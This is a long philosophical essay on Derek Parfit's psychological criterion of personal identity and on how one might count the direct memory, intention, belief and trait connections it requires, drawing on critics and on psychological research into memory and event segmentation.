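# Counting the psychological connections between a person at one time and at another

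## Parfit's criterion and what it asks us to count

Personal identity over time is the problem of what makes a person at one moment the same person as someone at another. Some philosophers appeal to the survival of a body, or of enough of a brain, and others to a soul. A third tradition, starting with John Locke in the seventeenth century, appeals to psychology, mostly memory. On this view, what makes a woman of sixty the same person as a girl who broke her arm is that she remembers breaking it, or that a longer series of mental links connects her to the girl.

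Derek Parfit (1942–2017) gave this tradition its most discussed modern form. He thought that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts about brains, bodies and mental events, and that the psychological facts among them come in degrees. A person may have many memories, intentions and beliefs in common with their earlier self, or hardly any. For the connections to be enough, Parfit required at least half the number that hold over a normal day. He did not say what the normal number is or how to find it.

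### From Locke's memories to a number

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, begins section 78 with Locke's claim that nobody can have committed a crime that he does not now remember committing. As an account of survival, this is plainly false, because people forget things they have done. Parfit, for example, could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. He revises the account by letting memories overlap. A man may remember nothing of a day twenty years ago, but if on each day since then he has remembered some of the day before, an unbroken chain of memory connects him to it.

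Parfit then adds other links. An intention connects with the later act that carries it out. A belief, a desire or "any other psychological feature" connects two times when the person continues to have it. All of these are direct connections, and they come in two shapes that matter for counting. A memory joins two dated events, the experience and the later recollection, and so does an intention with its act; call these event connections. A belief that someone holds on Monday and still holds on Tuesday is a single state that lasts, which makes it a persistence connection. (The two labels are not Parfit's.)

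Parfit's earlier list, in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), was slightly different. He called three relations "direct", namely those between a memory and the experience, between an intention and the later action, and between different expressions of some lasting character trait. The third relation links two pieces of behaviour, whereas in the 1984 list the trait itself continues. This change can be ignored for the purposes of the theory, but it affects the count. If an irritable man snaps at people three times on Monday and twice on Tuesday, the 1973 wording allows six pairs of expressions, while the 1984 wording suggests one persisting trait.

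Parfit uses these links to define two relations. Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct connections, and it can hold to any degree. Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of *strong* connectedness, where connectedness is strong if the number of direct connections over every day is high enough. Between a person today and a person yesterday, he writes, there might be "several thousand direct psychological connections, or only a single connection". A single one would be too few to make them the same person.

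He concedes at once that "we cannot plausibly define precisely what counts as enough", since connectedness is a matter of degree. But he thinks he can still make a claim about it. The connections over any given day are enough if they come to "at least half the number that hold, over every day", and the lives that set this standard are those of "nearly every actual person". Write *n* for the number of direct connections between the two times, and *N* for the normal-day number. Then the two times are strongly connected when

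*n* ≥ *N*/2

If *N* is 1,000, for example, then 500 connections are enough and 499 are not. *Kritika psychologické teorie praktického zájmu* (Bělohrad 2011), a Czech critique of Parfit, uses the same figures. Nothing in Parfit's text favours 1,000 over 80 or 50,000.

In the first printing, Parfit compared "the number of connections" with half "the number of direct connections"; the corrected reprint refers to direct connections on both sides, so the same rule must produce both *n* and *N*. Read strictly, Parfit's "if" makes half sufficient for strong connectedness but allows that less than half might be enough too. Readers generally take half to be necessary as well. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, states that strong connectedness "requires" at least half, and Bělohrad says it lapses below half. This reading is more useful to test, because on the strict reading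 no count, however low, could show that two times are *not* strongly connected.

### What the threshold does

Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness is not transitive. Suppose that *N* is 1,000, so that strong connectedness requires at least 500 connections, and that every connection is a belief or trait that lasts. Of the 1,000 such states a woman has on Monday, 600 survive to Tuesday, when she also has 400 new ones. By Wednesday she has kept 600 of Tuesday's states, made up of 60% of the old ones and 60% of the new. She is strongly connected from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday, but not from Monday to Wednesday, because only 360 of Monday's states remain.

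Identity therefore cannot consist in strong connectedness, but it can consist in continuity, because a chain that runs from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday also runs from Monday to Wednesday, however little its two ends have in common. Parfit builds his Psychological Criterion of identity on continuity. Under this criterion, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. It would branch if surgeons divided one brain between two bodies and each resulting person carried on the same mental life. The chain must also keep to one direction in time. Otherwise the two people who came out of the surgery would be continuous with each other through the person they both came from. Parfit (1993) repeated this requirement in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*,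 in reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner.

In this structure the threshold applies to each link separately, so 500 connections count as much as 1,000, but 499 are too few to form a link. Since Parfit requires enough connections over *every* day, a single day that falls short breaks the chain between the days before it and the days after. Bělohrad compares this to a rule that a rope is useful only if nobody has cut more than halfway through it, and he remarks that people find uses for badly cut ropes.

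He takes a real case from Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*. Someone newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease can expect a stage at which the connections from one day to the next very probably fall below half the normal number. If concern for one's own future makes sense only where continuity holds, this patient has no self-interested reason to worry about pain or neglect in the late stage, which is very hard to believe. McMahan's remedy is to let chains consist of any degree of connectedness, with concern decreasing as the connections become fewer.

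I think the objection succeeds against the half mark as a condition for caring about one's future.

It weakens Parfit's overall position less than Bělohrad suggests, because Parfit holds that connectedness matters as well as continuity, and a future with 300 of 1,000 connections still has some connectedness. This reply becomes less convincing as the disease advances and the direct connections run out.

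Another objection is that half is arbitrary. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), Gustafsson repeated Brueckner's point that it is hard to see why this particular number should have any special significance. He added that a threshold may suit identity, which is all or nothing, but suits a theory of what matters in survival much less well, since what matters can plausibly come in degrees. Parfit's 1993 reply to Brueckner deals with branching and indeterminacy but does not address the choice of half. For most people on most days the fraction makes no difference, because if *n* is close to *N*, a threshold of a third or two thirds would produce the same chains. It starts to make a difference when illness or injury removes many connections at once, or when the two times are far apart.

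Parfit applies the test to times far apart when he asks whether he is strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. He answers that he is not, because the connections across those years are "many fewer" than those that hold over any day in the lives of nearly all adults. The left side of the inequality now counts connections across twenty years, but the right side is still based on a single day. *N* stays fixed whatever the interval, so the criterion applies to any two times in a life, such as a woman at forty and at fifteen.

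Parfit's evidence for his verdict of "many fewer" connections concerns memory alone. Most adults remember many experiences from the previous day, and he remembered few from any day twenty years back. He does not count the beliefs, tastes and skills he had kept all that time, and there may have been many. His verdict therefore already depends on some view about which connections to count.

### What Parfit left open

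In endnote 6 to Part Three, Parfit says that his suggestion "would need expanding" because "there are many ways to count the number of direct connections". He adds that some kinds of connection should have more importance than others, with more weight given to those that differ from person to person. The note gives no procedure for counting, and the main text gives no value for *N*. The phrase "several thousand" illustrates how widely connectedness can vary and is not an estimate of *N*.

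In 1973 Parfit described the connections between parts of a life as greater or less "in strength and number". Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, again said that they differ in both respects and generally become fewer and weaker over longer periods. Neither paper sets a threshold. The 1984 criterion does, but it mentions only number, so a vivid memory of yesterday's quarrel and a faint memory of yesterday's bus ride count as one connection each. The weights in endnote 6 would not obviously distinguish them either, since Parfit attaches those weights to kinds of connection, and both are memories of experiences.

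Another of Parfit's remarks limits how many of the connections can be memories of experiences. He allows that the continuities other than memory may be important enough for a person to survive complete amnesia. The onset of amnesia removes every connection through such memories, so if all connections count equally, the person survives by the criterion only if at least *N*/2 other connections remain. If *N* is 1,000, memories of experiences can supply no more than 500. A rule that splits yesterday's experiences finely enough to make memories most of the normal total would imply that complete amnesia ends the person, solely because of how the rule counts connections.

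Parfit does not always keep to his own list. In a later chapter, which Gustafsson quotes, he describes a sleeping pill that wipes out all memory of the last half-hour before sleep. He says that the person awake during that half-hour is not psychologically continuous with the person who wakes in the morning. That follows if only memories count. But nearly all of this person's beliefs, desires and traits presumably last the night, and each of them is a direct connection according to the list in section 78. Gustafsson notes that including them could restore the continuity.

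Anyone who wants to apply the inequality has to settle four things. The first is the unit, such as whether remembering a dinner is one connection or thirty, and whether a bad temper is one trait or a set of pairs of outbursts. The second is which mental items to include. Suikkanen's summary of Parfit lists memories, intentions, character, beliefs and values, and then adds "and so on", but a count needs a complete list. The third is how to weight the connections, if some are to contribute more than others. The fourth is the baseline *N*, which requires deciding whose days, and which days, set the standard. *N* also depends on the other choices. A rule that triples the number of memories also triples them on the normal day, so *n* can rise a long way without getting any closer to half of *N*.

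## Deciding what one connection is

Anna has dinner with her friend Ruth on Monday evening. Ruth is unhappy, and Anna promises to write to her. On Tuesday Anna writes the letter. Anna on Tuesday is directly connected to Anna on Monday, since she remembers the dinner, has carried out her intention and is still fond of Ruth. Parfit did not make the choices needed to determine whether this adds three connections or thirty.

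### Two shapes of connection

Anna's memory of the dinner and the link between her intention and the letter are both event connections. Her fondness for Ruth is a persistence connection.

Persistence connections are simple to count in principle. The count is the number of Anna's states on Monday that continue into Tuesday, so it cannot exceed the number of states she has on either day. Event connections need a different procedure, because one event can be linked to many others. If Anna thinks about the dinner at breakfast, on the bus and while writing, the dinner forms three pairs, one with each thought. With *a* events on Monday and *b* events on Tuesday, there can be up to *a* × *b* pairs. This is why three outbursts of temper and two more made six connections under the wording of Parfit (1973).

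The wording of *Reasons and Persons* suggests a way to avoid counting the same connection several times. Parfit writes that there are direct memory connections if someone "can now remember" some of the earlier person's experiences. Anna can remember the dinner whether she thinks of it three times on Tuesday or not at all, so each experience she can still remember counts as one connection. By the same rule, each intention she carries out counts as one, even if she writes the letter in several sittings.

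Parfit later uses the word "event" broadly enough to include even the continued existence of a belief, so that he can state his general view of persons more simply. The two connections still differ in structure, because a belief that lasts overnight is then one event covering both days, whereas a dinner and the memory of it are two events.

A single memory can be an event connection or a persistence connection, depending on which times we compare. If Anna broke her arm at seven and remembers it on Tuesday, the memory is an event connection between the day she broke it and Tuesday. Between Monday and Tuesday, the same memory is a persistence connection, because she had it on Monday and still has it. This fits a view of the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, quoted in Roache's *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, that remembering is a special case of keeping mental states one has acquired.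 A rule that counts only Anna's memories of Monday's experiences will give a lower total, because it leaves out the many older memories she keeps overnight.

The kind of connection an intention forms can also change. At noon on Tuesday, Anna still intends to write a letter but has not started, so the connection is an intention she has kept since Monday. By the evening she has written the letter, and the connection is between her intention and the act of writing it.

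### The causal condition

An earlier state and a later one can match without being connected. On Parfit's account of ordinary memory, someone remembers an experience only if she seems to remember it, she did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on the experience in the normal way. Parfit imagines being knocked unconscious in a climbing accident. His companion shouted something just before the fall and afterwards tells him what it was. Years later, Parfit seems to remember hearing the shout, and he may well have heard it. But Parfit writes that people cannot remember their last few experiences before such a blow, and that he has the apparent memory only because of what his companion told him. It is therefore not a memory and does not count as a connection.

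Parfit distinguishes three versions of his criterion by the cause each requires. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, the Wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the Widest accepts any cause at all. He argues for the broader versions, on which a machine that destroyed his body and built an exact replica elsewhere could preserve all his connections. But even the Widest version requires the later state to depend in some way on the earlier one, and the climber's apparent memory seems to fail this requirement too. His companion would have told him the same story even if the climber had been too frightened to take in the shout.

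For intentions, it is less clear how much the Widest version should count as a connection. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), part of a dissertation that tries to fill the gaps in Parfit's list, Max More describes a woman called Sarah who in 1994 forms the intention to read the complete works of Aristotle. She fails to start and abandons the plan after a few months. In one version of the story, a man called Brian, who knows nothing of Sarah, reads all of Aristotle the following year. Her intention matches his reading but had no effect on it, so there is no connection. In another version, Dr. Megalos, a fanatical devotee of Aristotle, hears that Sarah has given up, imprisons her and forces her to read Aristotle by threatening to kill her. Sarah's intention helped to cause her reading, because Megalos acted on learning that she had abandoned it, and the Widest version has no rule against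 such strange causes.

More also rejects this connection. On his view, an abnormal cause can preserve a connection only if it supports the typical functioning of the state in question, and intentions typically function by motivating acts. Sarah's old intention is part of how she came to be a prisoner, but it no longer motivates anything she does. She reads because she wants to stay alive. Copying a brain by machine would preserve this kind of connection, because the copied intentions would go on to motivate the replica.

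This seems the right place to draw the line, and it gives a usable test for more ordinary cases. Suppose Anna forgets her promise, and Ruth telephones on Tuesday to ask about the letter. If the call reminds Anna of the promise and she writes because she made it, the connection counts, since her intention motivated the act with some outside help. It does not count if she writes only to stop Ruth complaining. Anna may have both motives, and More allows for cases between mere coincidence and a direct causal link.

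Persistence connections also need a causal condition, though it is easier to overlook. Roache, drawing on Shoemaker, explains that the concept of memory includes causation, whereas mere similarity between someone's earlier and later traits or beliefs does not. Suppose Anna goes to sleep believing that Ruth is generous, loses the belief overnight because of a fault in her brain, and forms it again on Tuesday when a present arrives from Ruth. The belief appears on both the earlier and later lists of Anna's states, but it has not continued, so comparing the lists alone would give one connection too many.

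Some philosophers would drop the causal condition even for memory. *Personal identity and mental time travel* (Schechtman 2024) describes Kourken Michaelian's view that a properly functioning memory system can produce a genuine memory of an episode without using any information from the episode itself. If Anna has eaten with Ruth at the same table thirty times, her picture of Monday's dinner might come entirely from the other evenings. Michaelian may be right that this is remembering, but it is not a connection to Monday, because nothing she experienced on Monday contributed to it. A counting rule therefore needs its own causal condition, whichever theory of memory is correct.

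However, the rule cannot require that both ends of a connection belong to the same person, because the count is supposed to help settle whether they do. Parfit avoids this circle with quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, and Paul confirms that he saw it. As Roache (2006) explains in *A defence of quasi-memory*, from a quasi-memory of doing something I can infer that somebody did it, but not that I did. Parfit describes quasi-intentions in the same way. A person who is about to divide into two can decide now that one of the resulting people will travel and the other will stay at home. In a later paper, *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he says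 that similar claims hold for the other elements of psychological continuity.

So there can be direct connections between Jane today and Paul on the day of the storm, but too few to meet Parfit's criterion.

### Same content or similar content

Schechtman describes the usual picture of memory in theories like Parfit's as similarity of content over time plus a causal link. Requiring exactly the same content, rather than similar content, would exclude every memory. While Anna was making her promise, she could think "I am promising Ruth now". If that thought came back unchanged on Tuesday, she would be under an illusion, since she should now think that she promised yesterday.

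Memories also differ from the original experience in less trivial ways. According to Schechtman, memory researchers now agree almost unanimously that people reconstruct past episodes and seldom reproduce them exactly. In her example, she may remember last summer's dinner party and how much fun it was, but include a guest who was not there, a dish the host first served later, or a table the host had already replaced. Nobody would say that she has forgotten the party. Schechtman (2011), in *Memory and identity*, notes that Sven Bernecker's theory of memory likewise allows the content of a memory to differ slightly from the original.

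A counting rule can include this tolerance in two ways. One is to judge each memory as a whole and count it if it is accurate enough. The other is to divide it into parts and count the accurate ones. Suppose Anna wrongly remembers that Ruth's brother joined them for coffee. Her memory of the dinner still counts as one connection under the first method, while the second leaves out the coffee and treats the other parts as before. Dividing the memory makes the judgement easier, because most small parts are plainly right or plainly wrong, but it also makes the total depend more on how someone divides it.

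Another difficulty is that one memory may cover many experiences. Schechtman's earlier paper *The truth about memory* argued that autobiographical memory often summarizes and condenses, and so does not link two well-defined moments. Anna may one day have only a general memory of dinners with Ruth that winter. This is less of a problem for the count than it seems, because the inequality always compares two particular times. Between that Monday and a day ten years later, the general memory supplies at most one connection, and only if Monday's dinner helped to form it, which is hard to find out.

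The test for intentions is fulfilment, not sameness or similarity of content. Anna's letter fulfils her intention to write but does not resemble it. Fulfilment, like similarity, can be partial, for instance if she intended to write a long letter and sent a postcard. With beliefs and traits, similarity matters again, because it can be unclear whether one has changed or been replaced by a similar one. If Anna thought on Monday that Ruth would be low for weeks and thinks on Tuesday that it will be months, she has either revised one belief or exchanged it for another. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they give different counts.

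### One dinner under two rules

Under these conditions, Anna's case gives a definite number once we choose a grain. A coarse rule counts one connection for each remembered episode, each completed plan, and each general belief, desire or trait. A fine rule counts one for each part of these that Anna would mention separately if asked to describe them. The table includes only the connections that bear on the dinner and the letter, though Anna has many others between the two days.

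| Connection between Monday and Tuesday | Shape | Coarse rule | Fine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the dinner (arriving late, the corner table, the soup, Ruth's news about her job, her news about her mother, a joke about the waiter, the promise, the walk to the tram) | Event | 1 | 8 |
| Intention to write, and the letter (writing to Ruth, doing it on Tuesday, asking after her mother) | Event | 1 | 3 |
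| Belief that a letter would help (Ruth is low, she enjoys letters, she is at home this week) | Persistence | 1 | 3 |
| Desire to help (that Ruth should feel better, that she should not think herself forgotten) | Persistence | 1 | 2 |
| Habit of keeping promises | Persistence | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **17** |

The fine and coarse rules give different totals for the same evening and the same letter. The choice of rule doesn't change what happened to Anna, and neither total describes her mind more accurately.

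If connections had smallest parts, counting those might give a total that does not depend on anyone's choice of unit. One proposal treats two contents as separate if Anna could lose either and keep the other, but this does not lead to a smallest part. She could forget the soup and remember the bread, or forget the colour of the soup and remember its taste, or forget how hot it was. Questions about finer details eventually stop making sense to her, but there is no definite point at which they do. Psychologists' methods for dividing experience into events may do better, though they apply to memories and not to habits.

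Under the fine rule, the memory of the dinner goes from one connection to eight, but the habit of keeping promises stays at one because Anna has nothing to say about its parts. Event connections make up two of the five connections under the coarse rule and 11 of the 17 under the fine one. A finer grain can therefore change which kind of connection makes up most of the total, as well as increase the total.

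Parfit avoids this problem once, perhaps unintentionally. When he discusses quasi-memory by itself, he says that there is strong connectedness *of quasi-memory* if there are at least half as many connections of that kind as in most actual lives. This compares memories only with memories. His main criterion adds all kinds of connection together, so the result depends on how finely memories are divided relative to traits. When using the main criterion, it would help to report separate subtotals for event connections and persistence connections, so that readers can see which kind a verdict depends on.

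### Counting one fact twice

The table has separate rows for Anna's belief that a letter would help, her desire to help, and her intention to write. The row for the intention may be redundant. According to More, an intention results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the act will bring it about, and its contribution to connectedness derives from theirs. If the intention adds nothing of its own, its row should be removed, and the totals fall to 4 and 14.

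The better test is whether each connection could hold without the other. Anna might still believe that a letter would help, and still want to help, but never write one. Then the two persistence connections hold and the event connection does not. Or Ruth might send her a rude message on Tuesday morning, so that Anna no longer wants to cheer her up but writes anyway because she promised. Then the event connection holds without the desire. Since each kind of connection can hold without the other, they are separate, and the totals stay at 5 and 17. The belief and the desire gave rise to the intention, but that does not make them the same thing as the intention. More could still be right that the intention has little importance of its own, but that is a claim about weight.

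The test does remove some real duplicates. Anna could carry out her intention, in More's sense, only if it lasted until she wrote, so someone who counts the carrying out must not also count the intention's lasting since Monday as a connection. For a similar reason, the memory of the dinner is not a ninth connection on top of its eight parts. The fact that Anna has kept that memory since she went to bed on Monday does not add another.

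The test is less helpful for states that partly consist of one another. More suggests, for example, that a person's belief that God is their saviour may consist partly in a tendency to feel guilty or powerless, and partly in a habit of placing responsibility for their life outside themselves. A list that includes all three may then contain the same fact more than once, though someone could have the tendency without being religious. Abilities raise the same difficulty. More adds them to Parfit's list as a separate kind, but observes that many abilities partly consist in a disposition. We may hesitate, for instance, to say that someone is able to write a book if she has no inclination to write. In such cases it is unclear whether to count one connection or two, so someone counting carefully could only give a range.

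### Whether connections can be isolated

So far it has made sense to pick out one memory or belief and ask whether it has lasted. The most serious objection to counting is that mental contents do not come in separate pieces. Marya Schechtman and Marc Slors have both argued for something like this, for different reasons. They make a good case that connections depend on one another, but it does not follow that nobody can count them.

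Schechtman holds that a memory's content depends at least partly on its place in the rest of a person's psychology, so some of that content must be lost when a surgeon transplants the memory into a different mind. Bernecker (2011) calls this view constitutive holism in *Further thoughts on memory*. If surgeons gave a stranger Anna's memory of her promise, he would seem to remember a woman's face across a table and the words "I'll write to you". Anna remembers the face as that of an old friend with a sick mother. The stranger knows nothing of the friendship, so it is doubtful that he has the same memory.

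Parfit answers part of the objection in his discussion of Jane. Ordinary memories come with the belief that one is remembering one's own experience, but Parfit thinks Jane could drop this belief and keep the rest of the quasi-memory. This reply does not help much with the stranger, who lacks a whole background and not just one belief.

Bernecker replies to Schechtman on two grounds. The first is his preferred view, content externalism, which holds that the content of a mental state depends on the person's relations to the physical and social world. On this view, Anna's memory can be about Ruth because Ruth sat opposite her, and it could remain about Ruth even in the head of someone who knew nothing else about her. This seems right about whom the memory concerns, but it is less convincing about everything else the evening meant to Anna, which is what Schechtman thinks a transplant would lose.

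Bernecker also uses empirical cases like that of R.B. to cast doubt on the claim that autobiographical memories logically presuppose personal identity. After a head injury in a car accident, R.B. could recall events from his earlier life but did not feel that they had happened to him. He compared this to knowing how his parents had met. His memories then began to feel like his own again, "one by one", and after about eight months he seemed to own them all. Klein and Nichols, who describe the case in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, infer that the sense of identity has two components, one that delivers the content of a memory and one that generates the sense that it is mine.

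Roache rejects the view that R.B.'s memories were ordinary ones lacking only the sense of "mineness", so the case is weak evidence that a memory's content can survive intact without that sense. For counting, it is enough that R.B.'s report fits the view that memories are distinguishable and also depend on one another. He could tell his memories apart and say that some had changed while others had not. He also said that once he owned enough of them, it was as if he owned everything, which suggests that the memories influenced one another.

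Schechtman pointed out that on Bernecker's own theory some memories do not survive transfer to another person, and Bernecker concedes this part of her case. *Précis of memory*, his summary of his book, explains that a memory whose content refers to the rememberer can be true only if the rememberer had the original experience. Anna's memory that *she* promised to write would therefore be false in the stranger's head, though her memory of Ruth laughing at a joke could still be true. Schechtman grants that some memories can move between people, but says that the autobiographical ones, which theories of personal identity rely on, cannot.

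Much of this dispute concerns memories transplanted into another person, and Parfit's count for an ordinary day involves no transplants. Anna's memory of the dinner stays in her own mind on Monday night, among nearly all the same beliefs and feelings, so it keeps any content it would lose in a stranger's mind. Over ten years, her other beliefs and feelings may change so much that her memory of the promise has a different sense for her, for instance if Ruth has since betrayed her. Holism is then a reason to expect fewer connections to pass the test of similarity as time goes on, and a count can record that decline.

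Holism would defeat this way of counting connections only if a connection required identical content. Suppose holism is true, so that the content of each mental state depends on the content of every other. Anna learns something new each day, so all her beliefs on Tuesday would differ slightly from Monday's, and if continuing required identical content, none would have continued. The same would be true of everybody. If it were also true of memories and intentions, the normal-day number *N* would be zero, and *n* ≥ *N*/2 would hold even between Anna and a complete stranger. This is a good reason to require similar rather than identical content. The earlier discussion of human memory supports the same requirement without appealing to holism.

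Dependence does affect how the count changes. If Anna had learned on Tuesday morning that Ruth had invented her troubles, she would probably have lost her belief that Ruth was low, her desire to help and her intention to write all at once, and the coarse total would have dropped from five to two. So *n* may fall in jumps, but there is still a number before the discovery and a number after it. Chess players can number the moves in a game even though whether a move is a sacrifice or a blunder depends on the rest of the game. Unlike chess, mental life has no rules for what counts as a single item, but that is the problem of grain, and it would remain even if every memory were entirely self-contained.

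Schechtman also gives what she calls an engineering version of the argument. If the brain stores many memories in one set of connections between neurons, as a model that Bernecker cautiously favours implies, it seems impossible to transplant only a few of them. This is a strong objection to the surgery in Parfit's story about Jane, but it gives no reason to doubt that Anna can remember the soup and the joke about the waiter, or that these are two things she can remember.

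In *The Identity of Persons*, Ambrus (2020) also defends quasi-memory against Schechtman, along with quasi-belief and quasi-desire. But he concludes that the psychological continuity view fails because it leaves out identification, which he thinks is necessary for being the same person. If he is right, even a correct count of connections could omit something that identity requires.

Slors (1998), in *Two conceptions of psychological continuity*, argues that orthodox theories overlook how mental contents that do *not* resemble one another belong together. Garavaso, in *Psychological Continuity*, quotes passages in which Slors compares a thought to an event in a story, because the thought gets its full sense only from the deliberation it belongs to. Slors calls the relation narrative connectedness. It holds when one content is needed both for the full meaning of another and for making sense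 of its occurrence. Garavaso gives the example of her son asking for a sweater. She remembers his request, wants to find good yarn, plans the knitting and is pleased with the result. Each of these states would make little sense without the others, though none is a copy of an earlier one.

A tally of retained items could miss this completely. Slors imagines someone tampering with a person's brain every other day, each time destroying and replacing about a third of the psychological connections. More than half the connections survive each operation, so by Parfit's criterion it is the same person throughout, although none of the original traits, values or plans may be left within a week. The example is a persuasive criticism of the criterion but not evidence against counting, because it works only if we can say roughly how much each operation leaves in place.

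Baggini (1996), in *Psychological Reductionism About Persons*, thinks that connectedness holds between whole persons at particular times, not between individual thoughts. He also thinks that the kind of connectedness, rather than a sufficient number of connections, makes a mental life unified. On that view, even a definite count of connections would not settle whether a mental life is unified.

Garavaso reports that Slors means narrative continuity to supplement Parfit's connectedness, not to replace it, so he does not want to stop counting connections. He is a little unfair to Parfit's list if he takes it to contain only links between similar contents. From the start, the list included the link between an intention and the act that carries it out. These are as dissimilar as anything in the story of the sweater, and their link causes no special problem for counting.

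A counting rule could include more links of this sort. On Monday Anna hears Ruth's news, worries about her and promises to write. On Tuesday she chooses her words, posts the letter and feels relieved. Each of Tuesday's three states makes sense partly because of Monday's three, so there could be as many as nine narrative connections between the two days. But Slors is interested in whole sequences, and someone who treated each sequence as one connection would count only one here.

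## Counting memories and intentions

On Tuesday evening, Anna remembers Monday's dinner with Ruth. She also remembers her first day at school, last summer's holiday and a film she saw in March, and she already had those memories on Monday. Anyone counting the memories that connect the two days has to decide whether to include the older ones.

### Memories of Monday and memories kept since Monday

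Parfit's wording allows two readings of which memories count. When he compares himself with his self of twenty years earlier, he mentions only memories of experiences from that time. This suggests a narrow reading, on which only Anna's memories of Monday count. His list of direct connections suggests a wide reading, on which every older memory that lasts from Monday to Tuesday adds a persistence connection.

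Suppose that on Tuesday Anna can remember 40 of Monday's experiences, and that she has also kept all but ten of the 5,000 older memories she had on Monday. The narrow total, which includes only memories of Monday's experiences, is 40. The wide total, which also includes the older memories she kept, is 5,030. If a sedative had stopped her brain from forming any lasting memory of Monday, the narrow total would be zero, but the wide total would still be 4,990, more than 99% of what it would otherwise have been. The wide total would therefore barely reflect the loss of a whole day. The narrow total has the opposite fault, since it would still be 40 if an illness on Monday night had destroyed all 5,000 older memories and spared Monday's.

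The wide reading also makes it harder to survive complete amnesia, which Parfit thinks is possible. If Anna's day were typical, she would need at least 5,030 connections of other kinds to balance her memories on the wide reading, but only 40 on the narrow one.

Parfit's list, taken literally, requires the wide reading. But it is better to count memories of Monday itself separately, so that a large number of older memories can't hide the loss of that day's. Over twenty years, one count measures how much Anna remembers of a single day, and the other measures how many of the memories she had on that day she still has. Parfit's evidence about himself concerns only how much he remembers of a single day.

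### What counts as one memory

One possible unit is the memory trace, the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain. Researchers could in principle count memories by examining the brain if each experience left a separate trace, but memories probably share connections between neurons, and nobody knows how many connections the memory of one dinner uses. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, cites estimates of between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synapses in a brain, and adds that the brain is so redundant that many synapses may contribute nothing to memory.

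Acts of recalling are easier to observe, but the count concerns what Anna *can* remember. Finding that out requires prompting her, and the result depends on the prompt. Talarico (2021), in *Replicating autobiographical memory research using social media*, tested one person's memory with an app that brought back posts and photographs from the previous six years, and found that pictures prompted more remembering than text. A photograph of the corner table might therefore bring back a memory that a written note would not, adding a connection to Anna's count, so a counting rule has to specify the kind of prompt.

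The most promising unit is the event as the person's own mind divides it. Psychologists study these divisions by asking people to press a button whenever one event in a film ends and another begins. In *The limited reach of surprise*, 18 people did this with films made up of distinct scenes. After correction for each person's reaction time, at least 11 of them marked each change of scene, and no more than four agreed on any other moment. Age seems to make little difference. In *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus*, 14 adults with an average age of 20 found 82% of the 12 expected boundaries in a film, and 14 with an average age of 74 found 86%. Agreement within each group, measured as a correlation (1 is perfect), was 0.73 for the younger adults and 0.69 for the older ones.

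This is good evidence that people divide a film in similar places, though clear scene changes make agreement easier in a film than in an ordinary day. It is weaker evidence that they find the same *number* of events. Viewers of the film used in *Exogenous features versus prior experiences modulate different subregions of the right IPL* pressed the button 140 times on average, with a standard deviation of 33.5, so viewers one standard deviation below and above the average would have about 107 and 174 events. Hodgetts, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in experiential diversity shape event segmentation granularity*, showed 157 young adults the same eight-minute Hitchcock drama. Those whose social lives and surroundings had been more varied over the past month tended to mark more events, with a modest correlation of 0.27.

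These differences matter because Parfit's criterion compares one person with nearly everyone else. If most people divide a day into 20 events and Anna divides it into 40, she could forget half of Monday and still have as many memories of it as they normally have. Researchers can make people's counts more uniform by setting a cut-off, but the cut-off then affects the count. *The neural basis of event segmentation*, for example, counted a moment in *Forrest Gump* as a boundary only if at least 5 of 16 viewers had pressed the button near it. Requiring eight would probably have left fewer events.

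*More Than Boundaries* (Sastre Gomez, Defina and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful figure, based on real days. In the study, 41 people in Australia each wore a phone around their neck for 14 days. The phone took a picture every ten minutes from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Each night or the next morning, they went through the pictures and marked where events began and ended. They recorded 4,772 events, or about eight per person per day. The true figure is probably higher, because the phones missed the late evening, some data were lost, and a short event like Anna's walk to the tram could easily fall between two pictures.

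People can also divide their experience much more finely when asked. Film viewers asked to mark the smallest meaningful units typically mark one every few seconds. At one every five seconds, 16 waking hours would contain 11,520 units, but Anna could not remember most of them on Tuesday. The number of events in a day is therefore only a starting point for estimating the number of memories.

### What people still remember

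*Retention of autobiographical memories* (2009) tested 878 people on one recent event that each had recorded on a website 2 to 46 days earlier. They forgot details faster than they forgot what had happened or when, so a fine-grained count of connections falls faster than a coarse one. Suppose that after six weeks Anna still remembers the dinner, but only three of the eight details she could give on Tuesday. The coarse count is still one, but the fine-grained count has fallen from eight to three.

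For longer periods, the best evidence comes from psychologists who tested themselves on their own diaries. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, Storms (2024) used entries he had written over 24 years without planning to study them. A program showed him the entries in random order, with dates and names hidden. He counted an event as remembered only if he could recall something that wasn't in the entry. He remembered 1,625 of 2,542 events, or 64%.

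That figure would be far too high if applied to everything that happened to him, because he wrote only when he felt like it and about what seemed important. Spread over the whole period, the 1,625 events come to about one every five days. He must remember some events he never wrote down, but this rate suggests that someone trying to recall a randomly chosen day from many years ago will often remember nothing. So Parfit was probably right that he had few memories of experiences from twenty years earlier.

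Storms also found it hard to say whether he remembered an event. He rated each memory on a seven-point scale, and even the events he had scored as remembered averaged only 4.5. He suggests that he may recall hardly more than "half of the event", and adds, "whatever that means". A count of whole events treats such a memory as equal to a complete one. Counting details would work better, but only if someone could say what the full set of details was.

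Memories are also hard to date. Storms gave the exact date for about 2% of the events and was wrong by 545 days on average. A memory still connects him to the day of the experience even if he gets the date wrong, but anyone relying on his testimony would assign the connection to the wrong day.

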